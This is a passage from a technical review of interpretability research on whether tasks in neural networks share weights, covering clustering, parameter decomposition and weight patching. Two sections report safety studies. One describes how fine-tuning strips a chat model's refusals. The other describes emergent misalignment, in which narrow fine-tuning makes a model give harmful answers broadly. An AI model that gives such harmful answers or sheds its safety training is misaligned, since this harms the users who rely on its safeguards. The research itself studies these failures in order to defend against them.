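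Filan also tested whether tasks with natural parts produce more clusterable networks. One dataset put two digits side by side and labelled each image with their sum modulo 10, so a network could read the digits separately and combine them at the end. In the comparison dataset, both digits were always the same and the label was that digit. The n-cuts of the networks that had to add were further below those of their shuffled copies, but were no lower than those of the comparison networks.

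Networks can become clusterable even when their task has no subtasks. In another experiment, Filan trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were relatively clusterable, about as much as networks trained on real images. When there were too many random images to memorise, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Clusterability therefore seems to come from fitting the training data, whether or not the data have structure that could be divided up.

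The groups have some functional significance. Filan compared them with random groups of the same size from the same layer. Removing a group found by clustering caused an unusually large drop in accuracy more often than chance would predict, though the average drop was not always larger. It was also easier to find an input that activated all the units in such a group at once. But the groups didn't specialise in particular classes of image.

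In 2022, other researchers studying modularity reported, citing Filan, that repeating the experiments with a different measure showed no more modularity than chance. The report is second-hand and includes no numbers, so it is hard to assess. Filan's 2024 thesis still presents the n-cut results as positive. The two findings are compatible because the measures may respond to different properties of a network.

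Another known weakness of the n-cut is that rescaling a ReLU unit's weights changes the n-cut but not the network's function. When Filan trained networks to be more clusterable, he had to rescale the weights after every step, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut without making the network more modular.

### Do separate groups do separate jobs?

The network that Béna and Goodman built from two halves, each with its own digit, gives an idea of how much separation groups need before they specialise. If *p* is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist, their structural modularity score is

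*Q* = ½ (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

On two of their three measures, they found a threshold for specialisation at *Q* = 0.49, which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.01. These two measures were how well a half could identify each digit through a bottleneck of five neurons, and how closely the half's activity followed each digit. The third measure, which used weight masks, was how many of the weights selected for reading a digit lay in that digit's own half. It rose gradually from the start, but not by much until *Q* was around 0.4, where *p* is 0.11.

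The share of this network's connections that run between the halves is *p*/(1 + *p*), so specialisation required that share to be below about 10% on the most lenient measure and 1% on the others. With two groups, an average of more than 16% of the connection weight in Filan's MNIST networks left its group, and with seven or ten groups, more than 60% did. The comparison is rough because one study counts connections, the other measures their weight, and the architectures differ. Still, it suggests that Filan's groups are much too entangled for us to expect each to have its own subtask.

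Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler score. They clustered the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix at a time and calculated

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside the groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With *k* groups of equal size, *C* would be 1/*k* by chance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *C* was only about 0.6 with two groups, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues also tried clustering weights by their gradients, reasoning that weights that change together during training probably belong to the same circuit. This helped a little, but the groups remained highly enmeshed.

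They then trained networks to be modular by adding a reward for high *C*. They divided the units into four arbitrary groups beforehand and let training adapt to the division. This separated the groups well. For instance, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no weights between groups.

However, the separated groups were no more specialised than groups in ordinary networks. In a modular CIFAR-10 network, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry problems, groups hardly specialised in either the modular or the ordinary version. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that specialisation may exist at a different level of detail from the ones they tested. The one practical benefit of the separation was smaller circuits for individual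 CIFAR-10 classes.

Separating a network into modules isn't enough to give each one its own subtask. For example, a network could have two disconnected halves, each of which receives both digits and can both add and multiply. Its structure would be perfectly modular, but neither half would have a subtask of its own.

### Splitting the weights instead

Another limitation of clustering is that it puts each unit in exactly one group. If one unit serves both addition and multiplication, no grouping of units can separate the two. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing up the weights, so several components can pass through the same unit.

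The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Unlike in the singular value decomposition, the directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns. The method chooses the components by their effect on the network's behaviour. Only a few should be necessary on any given input, and removing any of the others should not change the output.

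Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned these requirements into a training procedure, SPD. For each component *c* and input *x*, a small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance *g*(*x*) between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies the component by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 gets a random strength. The training loss has four parts:

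| Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Difference between the original output and the output with randomly weakened components |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same difference when only one matrix at a time has weakened components |
| Importance minimality | Sum of *g*(*x*)^*p* over all components, for a chosen power *p* > 0 |

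The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus the other three losses, weighted by β₁, β₂ and β₃. Without the last of these, the auxiliary network could avoid every error by giving all components an importance of 1. The layerwise loss is included because weakening every matrix at once makes training noisy.

Randomly weakening the unimportant components is a stricter test than deleting them all at once. In the earlier example of a network that computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₂, deleting the last two terms together leaves the output unchanged, so a test that only deletes components together could classify both as unimportant. But weakening them by different amounts changes the output, so SPD would classify both as important, which describes the network more accurately.

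### Toy networks with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest network squeezes five input features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Usually only a few features are present at once, and each uses only its own column of *W*, so the correct decomposition has five components, one per column. SPD used five of its 20 available components and left the rest close to zero. The five had an average cosine of 1.000 with the true columns and were 99.3% as long. An earlier method from some of the same researchers, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made its components about 10% too short.

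A harder test used a network trained to calculate *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. In the matrix that feeds the neurons, SPD found 100 components, one for each function. Each component was spread over many neurons, so clustering the neurons could not have separated the functions. SPD also found the right components when the neurons were divided among two or three layers.

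The matrix that carries the neurons' results to the output provides a direct test of whether the functions share weights or use separate ones. SPD split it into 50 components, many of which were important even when only one input was active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these components together as a single mechanism that all 100 functions share. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 components, roughly one for each function.

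Bushnaq and colleagues did not know beforehand which result was right. They favour SPD's because its components reproduce the network's computations more closely. But whether the functions appear to share the output matrix under SPD depends partly on β₃, the strength of the importance penalty, which the researcher chooses. When β₃ was too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one component per function, though with larger reconstruction errors.

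### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds two losses. One comes from searching for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. The other penalises components that are important on many inputs, to discourage combining unrelated mechanisms in one component.

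The method could use up to 38,912 components across the model's 24 attention and feed-forward matrices. It used 9,972, and an average of 205 were important at each position in a text. In separate runs, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the limit from half to four times the original, and the number of components in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is encouraging, because a number that grew with the limit would reflect the method more than the model. The number did grow for transcoders, a popular alternative that replaces a layer with a wider, sparser approximation.

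The decomposition is only approximate. Randomly weakening the components classed as unimportant raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model reached after about 27% of its training. Deliberately chosen removals can do far more damage. The output's divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some components classed as unimportant can still matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a search can exploit random noise in circuitry the model isn't using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

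### One mechanism across several attention heads

In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues examined most closely, the query and key components usually spanned several heads, although researchers usually study attention one head at a time. For example, one query component and one key component together made heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component sharply reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong.

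The same query component also worked with a second key component, which responded to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together, the two components directed attention to the last boundary in the text, such as a full stop. The two behaviours therefore shared a query component but used different key components, often in the same heads. Merullo and colleagues' comparison of whole heads could not have detected this kind of partial sharing.

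### Following a circuit

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components needed for this one prediction and found 150. They then traced how strongly the components influenced one another, and found two main pathways:

- Components in the first layer respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost".
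- Other components respond to the verb "lost" and raise the probability of a pronoun.

Removing one attention component from the first pathway changed the model's top prediction to "his".

They also repeated the search without random or adversarial removals, keeping only as many components as it took to predict "her". The resulting six-component circuit assigned "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when they brought back the worst combination of the other components, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the 150-component circuit under the same test. The six components were enough to predict "her", but they left out most of the computation that normally contributes to that answer.

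Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research that finds subnetworks by masking. It could also affect masks trained on named subtasks. For example, a mask trained on addition might omit weights that the full network needs to keep other pathways from interfering with addition. To test for this, one could restore some of the discarded weights and check whether the network still adds correctly.

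### Editing one component

If a component has a specific function, editing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a component that was important mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons in ordinary text. They replaced its output direction with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

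Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA modules trained to do the same thing. A module trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. A module trained on 947 examples did better on both. They chose the task because the model had a few components devoted to emoticons, so the edit shows that such control is possible in a favourable case.

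### Comparing two subtasks by their components

Researchers could also use a decomposition to test for shared circuitry. For example, they could decompose a network that adds and multiplies, then record which components are important on each kind of problem. Components important on both would be candidates for shared mechanisms, such as digit readers. Unlike a mask search, this wouldn't require separate training for each subtask, because the components are the same for every input. Researchers could also notice groups of components that nobody had thought to look for.

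Bushnaq and colleagues did a small version of this with "The prince lost", for which the model predicts "his". The circuit had 160 components, including 95 of the 150 in the princess circuit, at the same positions. These shared components included the pathway that responds to "lost", but the components that carry femaleness were absent from the prince circuit. We would expect this pattern if the two predictions shared one subtask and differed in another.

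Two random selections of these sizes from the roughly 10,000 components would share only two or three. That baseline is too low, because some components are important almost everywhere. For example, the princess circuit and the circuit for predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >" both used the same key component in the last layer, which directs attention to the previous word. This mechanism is so general that its presence in both circuits is weak evidence about how the two tasks are related. A better baseline would be the overlap between circuits for unrelated prompts.

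A shared component can also be an artefact of the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues saw some evidence that certain components took part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the component's input direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Two subtasks could then appear to share a component that is really two mechanisms added together. Checking whether the input points the same way along that direction on both subtasks would help detect such cases.

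Each component also belongs to only one matrix, but a mechanism such as an adder may span several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore combine components into larger mechanisms by grouping those that tend to be important at the same time. Their grouping method currently misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions in the text, and they didn't tune it carefully.

### Is there one right decomposition?

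There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of components. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is the sum of one component that copies the horizontal part of the input and another that copies the vertical part. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would work equally well.

Requiring that few components be important on each input removes some of this freedom. Suppose addition problems use only the horizontal direction and multiplication problems only the vertical one. Each problem then needs one component if the matrix is split along those directions, but two if it is split along the diagonals. The method should choose the first split and so correctly find that the subtasks are separate. But if every problem uses both directions, nothing favours one split over another. For example, in a toy network that contained an identity matrix,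 SPD found the right number of components, but their individual directions were arbitrary.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) that the weights alone don't determine which components correspond to mechanisms the model uses. They also object that VPD judges components by the model's final output, which gives a weak training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model.

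Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each component to a feature of the model's activations. It learns a set of sparse features, and component *c* is switched on only when feature *c* is present:

*ŷ* = Σ_c *g*_c (*v*_c · *x*) *u*_c

Here *g*_c is 1 if feature *c* is present and 0 otherwise. Training minimises both the difference between *ŷ* and the matrix's real output *Wx* and the error in reconstructing the activations from the same features. This penalises a split that fits the matrix but doesn't correspond to features in the activations.

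Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix from each of three language models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. They showed a separate judging model four examples on which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For components from Gemma-2-2B, the judging model was right 62% of the time with ASPD and 20% with VPD, the rate expected from guessing. ASPD's components were also much less redundant, with an average overlap of 0.03 between the tokens on which two components were active, compared with 0.44 for VPD.

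VPD's chance-level score suggests that it failed to learn anything useful in this setting. In Bushnaq and colleagues' own small model, VPD's components did about as well on a similar test as those of standard transcoders. Adding ASPD's loss on the matrix's output to VPD improved its results, which supports the argument about the weak training signal, but ASPD still did better.

ASPD also lacks some of VPD's safeguards. Its components don't have to add up to the original weights, and training doesn't check whether the unused ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements, with mixed or negative results. But the requirements stop VPD from learning many narrow components in place of one general mechanism. ASPD has exactly as many components as features, so if a larger set of features splits "digit" into "digit in a date" and "digit in a sum", the components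 may split the same way. Two subtasks that use the same digit reader could then appear to use different ones.

Researchers already knew the main attention heads GPT-2 uses to work out which of two named people receives a gift. Without any labels for this circuit, ASPD found components for its known steps, such as detecting a repeated name, and showed how these components pass information between heads. This is evidence that ASPD finds real mechanisms. Cao and colleagues suggest that a similar method could compare a fine-tuned model with its base and identify which mechanisms changed, but leave this for future work.

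## Do overlapping weights mean a shared function?

Two subtasks can depend on the same weights without sharing a computation. Suppose the updates for addition and multiplication overlap far more than unrelated fine-tunes do, or a mask search finds that both operations need the same weights. The common weights may affect almost everything the network does, or each subtask may use them for something different. To find out whether the subtasks share a computation, researchers have to change the network and measure what happens to each subtask.

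### Useful and harmful learning

Ponkshe and colleagues ran such a test on safety training in a study published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. Some proposed defences assume that safety has its own subspace of the weights, so filtering later updates through that subspace would protect it.

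The study covered Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It compared four updates:

- the alignment update, from the base model to the developer's aligned version
- a safety update, from fine-tuning the base model only on safe answers
- a useful update, from fine-tuning the aligned or safety-tuned model on 20,000 maths problems
- a harmful update, from fine-tuning the same model on 4,000 harmful answers

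Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the useful or harmful update that lay in the strongest output directions of the alignment or safety update. They added this part back to the model, measured the model's accuracy on maths problems, and had another language model score the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. As controls, they used randomly selected directions from the same update and the directions of a random matrix.

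The strongest directions preserved more of the improvement in maths than random directions did, even though they held no more energy. They also preserved more of the harmful update's effect.

A third fine-tune used 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. The table shows maths accuracy and harmfulness after adding different parts of the resulting update to the aligned Qwen models.

| Part of the update added | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
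|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47%, 1.55 | 61%, 1.47 | 74%, 1.30 |
| Strongest half of the alignment directions | 55%, 1.80 | 65%, 1.69 | 75%, 1.60 |
| Random half of the alignment directions | 53%, 1.63 | 64%, 1.62 | 76%, 1.46 |
| Half the directions of a random matrix | 52%, 1.68 | 64%, 1.57 | 75%, 1.48 |
| All | 60%, 2.16 | 73%, 1.99 | 81%, 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the strongest directions preserved more of the learned maths and harmfulness than the controls did. In the largest model, they preserved more only of the harmfulness. The differences in maths are small enough to be noise, so these figures only weakly support the claim of equal amplification. They clearly contradict the idea that confining an update to the main alignment directions would make it safe.

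When Ponkshe and colleagues removed the main alignment directions from the mixed update, this didn't separate the two kinds of learning either. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster.

They then measured the overlap between the updates themselves. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, and the useful and safety updates overlapped most in the safety-tuned models. The harmful and safety updates were not the most overlapping pair in either case, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training.

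Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the common directions belong to learning in general. On this reading, changing the weights along these directions has a large effect on behaviour, whatever the change is for. This fits Altaf's finding that even unrelated fine-tunes overlap well above chance. The results also held for individual layers and for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

Part of the overlap in the aligned models could come from how the updates were made. The useful and harmful runs were both short fine-tunes of the same aligned model, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. That can't explain the result in the safety-tuned models, where the useful and harmful runs also started from the same model but the useful update overlapped more with the safety update.

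The study is good evidence against filtering updates through these subspaces, but it doesn't rule out separate safety circuitry. Its method looks for linear subspaces and ranks directions by the size of the change, so it could miss a weak but important direction. It would also miss a mechanism that depends on two directions being active together.

The projections also act only on the output side of each matrix, so they can't distinguish updates that have the same output directions but respond to different inputs. A model has to recognise which requests to refuse, so input directions are an obvious place to look for a difference.

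### Blocking a subspace in activations and in weights

The directions a computation uses when the network runs may also differ from those in which training changes the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) gives an example. Fine-tuning an aligned model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

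The study first looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. The main directions of this difference, up to four at each of three layers, formed the subspace.

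The author then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking the subspace in one of two places. The first method removed it from the activations *h* after each of the three layers, replacing *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *Q* are the persona directions. The second removed the same directions from the weight gradient, so the update could not write along them. Both blocks applied only during training, not during testing.

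| Matrices trained | Block during training | Broad misalignment | Reckless answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds | None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Seven kinds | Persona subspace, in activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven kinds | Random subspace, in activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Two kinds | None | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Two kinds | Persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 26.6% | 81.9% |
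| Two kinds | Everything except the persona subspace, in the weight gradient | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Blocking the subspace in the activations completely prevented broad misalignment, but blocking it in the weight gradient made no difference. Both results are possible if, for example, a frozen neuron in a later layer adds the persona direction *u* to the activations whenever it detects another direction, *v*, at right angles to *u*. Fine-tuning can train an earlier layer to write *v*, which moves the activations along *u* even though no weight update points that way.

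Filtering the gradient only stops a layer from writing directly along *u*. Removing *u* from the activations also blocks the indirect route, because it removes *u* whichever layer produced it. It also stops the training signal from flowing back through *u*, so training doesn't push the earlier layer to produce *v* to trigger the neuron.

Comparing weight updates with the persona subspace would therefore have been a poor way to judge how important the subspace was. In three published models with emergent misalignment, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce the misalignment.

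The last row of the table shows that writing along the persona subspace can still contribute to misalignment. Updates confined to at most 12 directions produced more than 40% of the usual misalignment. No matching run used 12 random directions, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the persona subspace.

The two methods also trained different sets of matrices, so each result should be compared with its own unblocked run. More seriously, blocking the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The block may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, rather than a mechanism specific to broad misalignment. The random control removed the same number of directions, but the model probably used those directions less. These results all come from one model.

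### Shared weights and transfer between seeing and drawing

If shared weights meant shared function, more learning should transfer between two tasks when a model uses more of the same weights for both. In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in models that can both interpret and generate images. They invented names for computer-rendered objects and taught a model each name in only one direction, either drawing the object from its name or naming it from a picture. Then they tested the other direction.

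They measured transfer relative to direct training:

transfer rate = (accuracy after training the other direction − original accuracy) / (accuracy after direct training − original accuracy)

A rate of 1 means that learning to name an object helps the model draw it as much as practising drawing would.

They measured sharing by recording which parameters each direction used and calculating the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets. For the model BAGEL, a count based only on gradients gave 0.961 because it included parts that received no data. The correct figure is 0.500, because each layer of BAGEL has one set of weights that both directions use and another of equal size that only drawing uses.

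| Model | Share of the backbone used by both | Transfer from drawing to naming | Transfer from naming to drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.500 | 0.539 | 0.924 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.873 | 0.291 | 0.473 |

The model with the smaller share of common weights showed more transfer in both directions, so a larger share doesn't guarantee more transfer. The comparison can't show that sharing is unimportant or harmful, because the two models also differ in size and in how they encode and generate images. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of sharing, and Qiu and colleagues decline to fit a trend.

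Their experiments within BAGEL are better controlled, and sharing clearly helped in them. They trained LoRA modules with a fixed total number of parameters and moved some parameters from the shared weights to the drawing-only weights. When they reduced the shared weights' rank from 32 to 8, the model still named the new objects perfectly, but its accuracy at drawing them fell from 53.1% to 24.2%.

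How well a learned name carried over to drawing also depended on which shared weights were trained. Training only the shared attention matrices gave 98.4% accuracy at naming but 7.8% at drawing, compared with 3.9% at drawing for the original model. Training only the shared feed-forward matrices gave 99.1% at naming and 33.9% at drawing. Naming and drawing both use both kinds of matrix, so counting shared weights would miss this difference. Qiu and colleagues suggest that attention learned a shortcut from the picture to the name, which doesn't help with drawing because the model has no picture to start from.

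They explain transfer mainly by where a concept enters the network. They edited the activations at a made-up name to point towards BAGEL's representation of pictures of the object. With this edit at layer 7 of 28, BAGEL drew the right object 58.4% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, the same kind of edit had no measurable effect, although drawing still used all the later layers.

The two directions also seem to need a common format. The edit worked in BAGEL and Janus-Pro, whose image encoders represent what a picture shows. It failed at every depth in two other models, whose image codes reconstruct small patches, even though one of them, Lumina-DiMOO, keeps words and images in a single vocabulary. Editing a made-up name to resemble a real word, such as "elephant", worked in both of these models, so the editing method doesn't explain the failures. Four models are too few to establish the rule,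 but they illustrate how two tasks can use the same weights without being able to use each other's information.

### Whole components and single neurons

Whether two tasks appear to share a circuit can depend on the size of the parts being compared. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks in five language models with up to four billion parameters. The tasks included two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives a gift, and science questions.

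For each example, they estimated how much each part contributed to the answer and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its 1,000 examples. They did this once for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and once for individual neurons within the feed-forward blocks. There were 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons as components.

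With EAP-IG, one method of estimating importance, the component circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. The neuron circuits barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

Li and Subramani then tested whether a circuit matters more to its own task than to others. They removed a task's own circuit and measured the drop in accuracy, then did the same with the circuits of the other five tasks:

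specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. The table gives the average gap for EAP-IG and for a second method, RelP. It also gives consistency, the share of a typical example's circuit that is also in the circuit for the whole task.

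| Parts | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing another task's components did almost as much damage to a task as removing its own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they covered only a small part of what the model used on any one example. Circuits that share few neurons can sometimes replace each other, so low neuron overlap doesn't by itself show that two circuits have different functions.

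In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can need the same block but different neurons in it. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text, whatever the task.

Li and Subramani split pairs of component circuits into common and exclusive parts to find out which parts, if any, were specific to a task. Removing the common part usually did the most damage, and removing an exclusive part generally hurt its own task no more than other tasks. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

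If removing either of two circuits leaves the model unable to do anything, the gap in the specificity test is zero even if the circuits have different functions. This is a particular risk when ablating whole feed-forward blocks. The circuits also depend heavily on the method used to find them. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average IoU of 0.23, which is lower than the IoU between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

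Li and Subramani argue that tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm. This affects how to interpret Merullo and colleagues' finding that two tasks shared 78% of their important attention heads. The new results don't directly contradict that finding, because most of the overlap in them comes from feed-forward blocks rather than attention heads. But they show why the 78% figure needs to be compared with the overlap between unrelated tasks.

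Even a single shared attention head can do different things for different tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the outputs of attention heads into words. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced words like "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital and words like "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

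Yang and colleagues tested this difference by copying activations between prompts. They took the heads' average activations from prompts that asked for capitals and inserted them into a prompt that didn't specify a task, such as "Japan:". The model then named the capital more often, whether the activations came from written instructions or from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, so the two tasks' activations were not interchangeable even though the tasks shared some of these heads.

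### Moving weights between models

Copying activations shows which information matters when a network runs, but not which weights produce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, introduced a method that copies the weights instead. It needs a base model and a fine-tuned version that is better at some task, and works as follows:

1. Choose one component, either an attention head or a neuron.
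2. Replace its weights in the base model with those from the fine-tuned model, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Run the patched model on the same inputs and measure how much of the difference between the two models disappears.

If *F* measures how well a model performs the task, the component's score is the average of

(*F*(patched) − *F*(base)) / (*F*(fine-tuned) − *F*(base))

For example, if the base model scores 0.2, the fine-tuned model 0.8 and the patched model 0.5, the component restores half of the difference.

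Sun and colleagues applied this to instructions about the form of an answer, such as avoiding commas or writing entirely in capitals. Scoring a long answer after every replacement is hard, so they used an internal measure for *F*. They averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without the instruction to get a direction, then measured how closely a model's activations matched it. Adding the direction to the base model's activations made the model follow the instruction more often, which supports using this measure.

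Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for a model with three billion parameters. A faster approximation multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of *F* and adds up the results for each neuron. It took six seconds and found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons from the full test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the agreement was only 49%, so Sun and colleagues recommend checking the best candidates with real replacements.

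Weight patching and activation patching often identified different parts of the model. For the instruction to write in capitals, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers. Removing a few of these heads severely impaired the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Weight patching mostly identified neurons in early layers, and restoring those recovered much more. Sun and colleagues interpret the heads as collecting and passing on information that the neurons help create. Two tasks could therefore depend on the same heads even if the information comes from different parts of the model.

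The most direct test of shared function compared six instructions. For each one, Sun and colleagues moved the weights of its 2,000 highest-scoring early neurons into the base model and measured the effect on all six. The instruction used to choose the neurons typically improved most, but the others also improved somewhat. The top neurons for different instructions had limited overlap. These results suggest partial sharing. The transfer test is stronger evidence than an overlap figure because it measures how the weights affect each task.

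The same test would work on a model fine-tuned on both addition and multiplication. One could find the neurons whose new weights restore addition, copy those weights into the base model, and see whether multiplication improves as well. If it does, the neurons help with both tasks. If only addition improves, they may still help with multiplication in combination with neurons whose new weights were not copied.

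That second result would be hard to interpret because components can depend on one another. Sun and colleagues found that removing a small set of early neurons could make the behaviour collapse suddenly, even though no single neuron accounted for it. Moving neurons one at a time could therefore miss a mechanism that works only as a group. A positive result can also be ambiguous, since the fine-tuned model differs from the base in many ways and some of the moved weights may just improve instruction following in general.

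Weight patching, like comparing updates, can't detect circuitry that fine-tuning left unchanged. Digit-reading circuitry inherited unchanged from the base model would score zero for both addition and multiplication, even if both relied on it.

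## Do different weights mean separate functions?

Two subtasks can also perform the same computation with different weights. Two networks may compute exactly the same function even when no reordering or rescaling of their units would make their weights match. Within one network, several circuits that share few parts may each be able to do the same job.

### One function, many sets of weights

The simplest case is a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them, so its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*. For any invertible matrix *M*, we can replace *W*₁ with *MW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹:

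(*W*₂*M*⁻¹)(*MW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

The function stays the same, but every entry of both matrices can change. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units are special cases.

Suppose a network has two subtasks, copying a number *a* to its first output and a number *b* to its second. Here are three sets of weights that do this perfectly:

| Network | Rows of *W*₁ | Rows of *W*₂ | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
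| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4 |
| Rotated | (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 4 |
| Sheared | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (1, −2) and (0, 1) | 12 |

In the separate network, deleting either hidden unit destroys one output and leaves the other intact, a perfect double dissociation. In the rotated network, the hidden units hold 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* and −0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, so deleting either one damages both outputs. Testing units one at a time would therefore reveal a module for each subtask in the first network and none in the second, although the two networks compute the same function.

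The signed cosine between their first-layer matrices is 0.8, and swapping the rotated network's units lowers it to 0. With hundreds of hidden units, a random rotation usually brings the cosine close to 0, and matching the units raises it only slightly.

### What noise and small weights rule out

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They compared these solutions using the dot products between hidden activations for different inputs, which measure how similarly a network represents those inputs.

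These similarities can vary a great deal. In the separate and rotated networks, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden activations at right angles. In the sheared network, they produce (1, 0) and (2, 1), which have a cosine of 0.89, so *a* and *b* look closely related even though the network still outputs them separately. Braun and colleagues could even choose weights that made the hidden activations trace the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Networks with the same hidden activations can also compute different functions in the next layer.

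They then asked which further requirements would fix the similarities. In the table, *X* is the matrix of training inputs.

| Requirement | What it keeps small | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| Good performance on new data | Error on a second dataset | Still free |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖² | Still free |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
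| Small weights | ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

Noise in the inputs passes through the whole product *W*₂*W*₁, so it affects all three networks in the example equally. Noise in the weights affects them differently, because the hidden activations multiply any error in *W*₂, and *W*₂ multiplies any error in *W*₁. A network with large intermediate values that later cancel is therefore sensitive to weight noise.

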